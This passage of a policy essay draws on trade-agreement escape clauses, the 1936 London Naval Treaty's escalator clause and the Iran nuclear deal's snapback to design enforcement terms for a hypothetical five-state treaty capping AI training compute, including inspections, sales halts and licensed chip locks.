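An escape clause lets a state stop performing a duty for a time without leaving the agreement. B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied such clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments that sign a trade agreement don't know how much pressure their own industries will later put on them. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure may break the agreement, and a government that foresees this may not sign. With one, a government can raise a tariff for a while, accept a penalty and then return to compliance.

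The escape fee must be neither too low nor too high. Suppose B would normally gain 2 from a month above the cap, but 12 in one difficult month out of 20. B would escape every month if the fee were below 2, and might cheat in the difficult month if it were above 12, because paying would never be worthwhile. A fee of 5 limits escapes to the difficult month and, if paid to A, more than covers the 3 that A loses. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, paying the fee also shows that the state intends to return to compliance.

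*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) examines a different way to deal with uncertainty. States that can't tell how an agreement's benefits will be shared may sign for a limited period and renegotiate once they know more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term because some countries, including West Germany and Italy, did not want to bind themselves forever. In 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. Finke's five-year term follows the same logic, though five years is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

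Escape clauses suit tariffs better than training caps, because a government can reverse a tariff increase but can't untrain a model. B might reasonably use an escape clause to postpone a routine inspection during a military emergency. A supervised exception is safer for training. B could apply to run one medical project above the cap while inspectors watched, and give the other states some computing time in return.

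### Battleships and an unanswered question

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 had a clause to deal with non-members that built what its members had agreed not to build. Japan had walked out of the negotiations and Italy refused to sign, so the treaty bound only the United States, France and most of the British Empire. The New Zealand Herald's *JAPAN'S NAVAL THREAT* (1938) traces the clause to the treaty of 1930, when France and Italy declined similar limits.

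The members agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 14 inches. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains two ways for these limits to rise. Under one, the gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose.

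What became known as the escalator clause allowed the other limits to rise. If a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded them, any member could depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others how far it meant to go and why. They would consult to keep the departure as small as possible, and after three months the member could go ahead without their consent.

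By early 1938 there were rumours of very large Japanese battleships. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for its building plans. In their inquiry, quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, they cited "persistent and cumulative reports" that they would find hard to dismiss without explicit assurances. Foreign Minister Koki Hirota gave none in his answer a week later, according to an account from III Publishing that appears to draw on the memoirs of Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state.

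An American correspondent in Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED* expected Washington to consult London and Paris mainly to avoid appearing to be in a private race with Japan. In early April, Tokyo indicated that it would not reply to the British and American notes (Evening Post, *JAPAN NOT REPLYING*, 1938). On 30 June, after three months of talks under the clause, the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the guns at 16 inches, as the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament (Hansard, 1938). Italy joined that December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

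The suspicion was correct, as Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. The escalator clause did not restrain Japan, and the new limit did not allow the members to build a ship to match the *Yamato*. But they raised the limit together, by 29 per cent, although each could have abandoned it alone. They also gained a member. The arrangement then lasted only 14 months before war ended it in practice, too short a time to show whether the new limit would have held.

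The members also acted without proof. The clause applied only if an outsider had authorised or built an oversized ship. Navy General Board notes that solid evidence of this was unavailable, but the three governments treated Japan's silence as sufficient. A compute treaty should explicitly let members respond if an outsider with enough chips fails to answer a specific question by a fixed date. The risk is that the outsider keeps silent for some other reason, and the members raise their cap to match a project that doesn't exist.

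### Iran and the reversed veto

The Iran nuclear deal had more elaborate clauses, which came under far more strain. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Britain and the European Union. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

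The Iran nuclear deal was drafted to prevent vetoes over inspections. If Iran and the inspectors disagreed about access to a suspicious site, five of the eight participants could settle the matter, and Iran had to open the site within 24 days of the request. Russia and China could not block access by siding with Iran, because the other five participants had enough votes.

The snapback clause let a permanent member of the Security Council use its veto to bring sanctions back, whereas normally it can use the veto to prevent them. A participant that alleged serious non-performance had to try a dispute procedure of about five weeks before notifying the Council. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If it adopted none, including because a permanent member vetoed it, the old UN sanctions returned.

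The United States was the first participant to stop performing. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States then restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. The snapback could hurt only Iran, and the deal had no comparable penalty for the United States. European governments set up a company to handle payments for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction.

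Iran kept to the limits for another year. It then abandoned them in stages, usually about 60 days apart at first, and offered to reverse each step if the Europeans delivered the promised trade.

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on its stockpile and on enrichment |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at an underground site |
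| January 2020 | Stopped observing the limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 per cent |
| February 2021 | Ended the extra inspections the deal required |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 per cent |

Iran argued that the deal permitted this, because a participant could stop performing "in whole or in part" if a serious complaint remained unresolved. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the case to the Security Council. That August the United States tried to trigger the snapback. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, mainly because the United States had left the deal.

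By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent usually needed for weapons. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. A resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four votes on 19 September, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China called the snapback invalid and refused to recognise it.

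As its drafters intended, neither Russia nor China could block the snapback clause. But it was not used until more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. Its one large penalty would probably end the deal, so European governments hoping for new talks kept putting it off. Smaller automatic penalties would have been easier to use, though Russia and China could still have chosen not to enforce them.

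Iran's gradual approach is also a warning to A. Each step was meant to get the other parties to keep their promises again, and none did. Iran could dilute its enriched uranium, but its engineers would still know what they had learned about advanced centrifuges. Ending the extra inspections made every later step harder to judge.

### Thresholds, rising caps and locked chips

Drafters could make some responses automatic. A minimum-participation rule would end the agreement if the members' share of the chips fell below, say, 75 per cent. The cap would lapse if B left, because the remaining members would hold only 70 per cent, but it would stay in force if E left, because they would still hold 90 per cent. Such a rule would write into the treaty the threat discussed earlier, to give up the agreement if a member leaves.

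The threat would still be hard to believe, because the other four could sign a new agreement among themselves. It would also be harmful if the parties fear accidents more than defeat, because B's exit would then release everyone from a restraint they still wanted. Minimum participation makes more sense as a condition for starting an agreement. Once it is in force, a fall below the threshold could require the remaining states to meet within 30 days and decide whether to continue.

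A cap that rises with an outsider's activity would apply the naval escalator to computing. If B left and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the others could go up to the same figure but no further, and they would continue to inspect one another. C would also have less reason to leave. If detection took one month and the others then had to wait three months, as in the naval treaty, their response would come after four months. A response that late would deter only a state with a discount factor of at least 0.84. Shortening the wait to one month would lower that threshold to 0.71.

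The naval version was easier to apply because a finished battleship is hard to hide and its size is roughly visible. Satellite images don't show a training run's FLOP count, and laboratories inside the coalition would have a reason to exaggerate B's progress. The rise in the cap should therefore require good evidence of a particular run and expire after a year unless the others renew it. A run by E should not trigger the rise, because a halt in chip sales would already hurt E badly, whereas a higher cap would start a race between A and B in response to a state with 10 per cent of the chips.

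Hardware measures are the only responses here that could physically stop a training run. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could build every new AI chip with a lock that needs regular approval from several countries. If a state left the agreement, the others would stop approving its licences and its chips would no longer work. Another suggestion is a switch that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. States could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. MIRI's draft requires none of these measures, but it permits verification methods that include letting the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it can't confirm compliance.

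The length of the licence determines how much B could do after the others stopped approving renewals. At the rate used throughout, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 290,000 chip-days. Even if B started just after a renewal, a 28-day licence could therefore stop such a run on up to about 10,000 chips, a weekly licence on up to about 41,000 and a daily one on up to about 290,000.

The states must also decide how many of them have to refuse. Suppose B's four partners judge independently, and each would refuse an honest B 10 per cent of the time and a cheating B 80 per cent of the time.

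| Refusals needed to stop B's chips | Chance of stopping an honest B | Chance of stopping a cheating B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 5% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 41% |

Two refusals look like the best compromise on these figures, but the four would read the same inspection report, and C, D and E might follow A. The chances would then be close to 10 and 80 per cent whatever the rule.

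Chip locks would also take time to introduce because existing chips don't have them. Chips from B's own factories might not have them either, and a major government might find a way around them. B could easily resent the locks, since its hospitals and banks would depend on its rivals' approval, which A could withhold during an unrelated crisis. A licence that expires is better than a permanent shut-off because the other parties can renew it after a false alarm.

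### The clauses applied to B

The most promising combination is MIRI's deadlines, the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule, a smaller version of the snapback and a faster version of the naval escalator. Suppose the five states had written these into their treaty, and A complained about the power reading on day 10 of a possible 29-day run.

| Day of the possible run | What happens | Who can prevent it |
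|---|---|---|
| 15 | B's explanation is due, and an inspection follows automatically | C, D and E, if all object within 12 hours |
| 16 | B admits inspectors and switches the site off until they finish | Nobody; refusal is a breach |
| 17 | If B has refused, A, C, D and E halt chip sales to it | Three of the four, by voting to resume sales |
| About 45 | If there is good evidence of a forbidden run, the others may match it | Three of the four, by voting to keep the cap |

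If the cooling system was at fault, inspectors could confirm it within a few days. The others would compensate B for the lost computing time, and nobody would have broken the cap. If B was training a forbidden model, switching off the site would stop the run 13 days before it finished.

If B locked the gate, sales would halt a day later without a debate about whether to punish it. Debate would be needed only to end the penalty, which avoids the years of hesitation seen over Iran. B could still finish its run on day 29, however, because it already has the chips. If those chips needed weekly licences, the last one would expire by day 23, before the run could finish. Without such licences, the treaty can only penalise B for continuing.

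The five states could rule out withdrawal during the first five years, then require 12 months' notice, with inspections continuing throughout. Such a commitment would be reckless for A if the cap could never move. The escalator makes it more tolerable because A could match B's run after a month without leaving the agreement or losing its right to inspect the others. If the five mainly feared an accident, they would omit the escalator and rely on the halt in sales.

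If the suspicious reading came from E, the deadlines would be the same but the cap would not change. E would need about 87 days for the run, so inspectors would have over two months left when they arrived.

Under these terms, A and B would both give up their vetoes over inspections, and B has at least as much reason to worry about A's laboratories as A has to worry about B's. The licences might be harder for A to accept, because under a rule of two refusals, B and one other state could switch off 40 per cent of the five states' chips.
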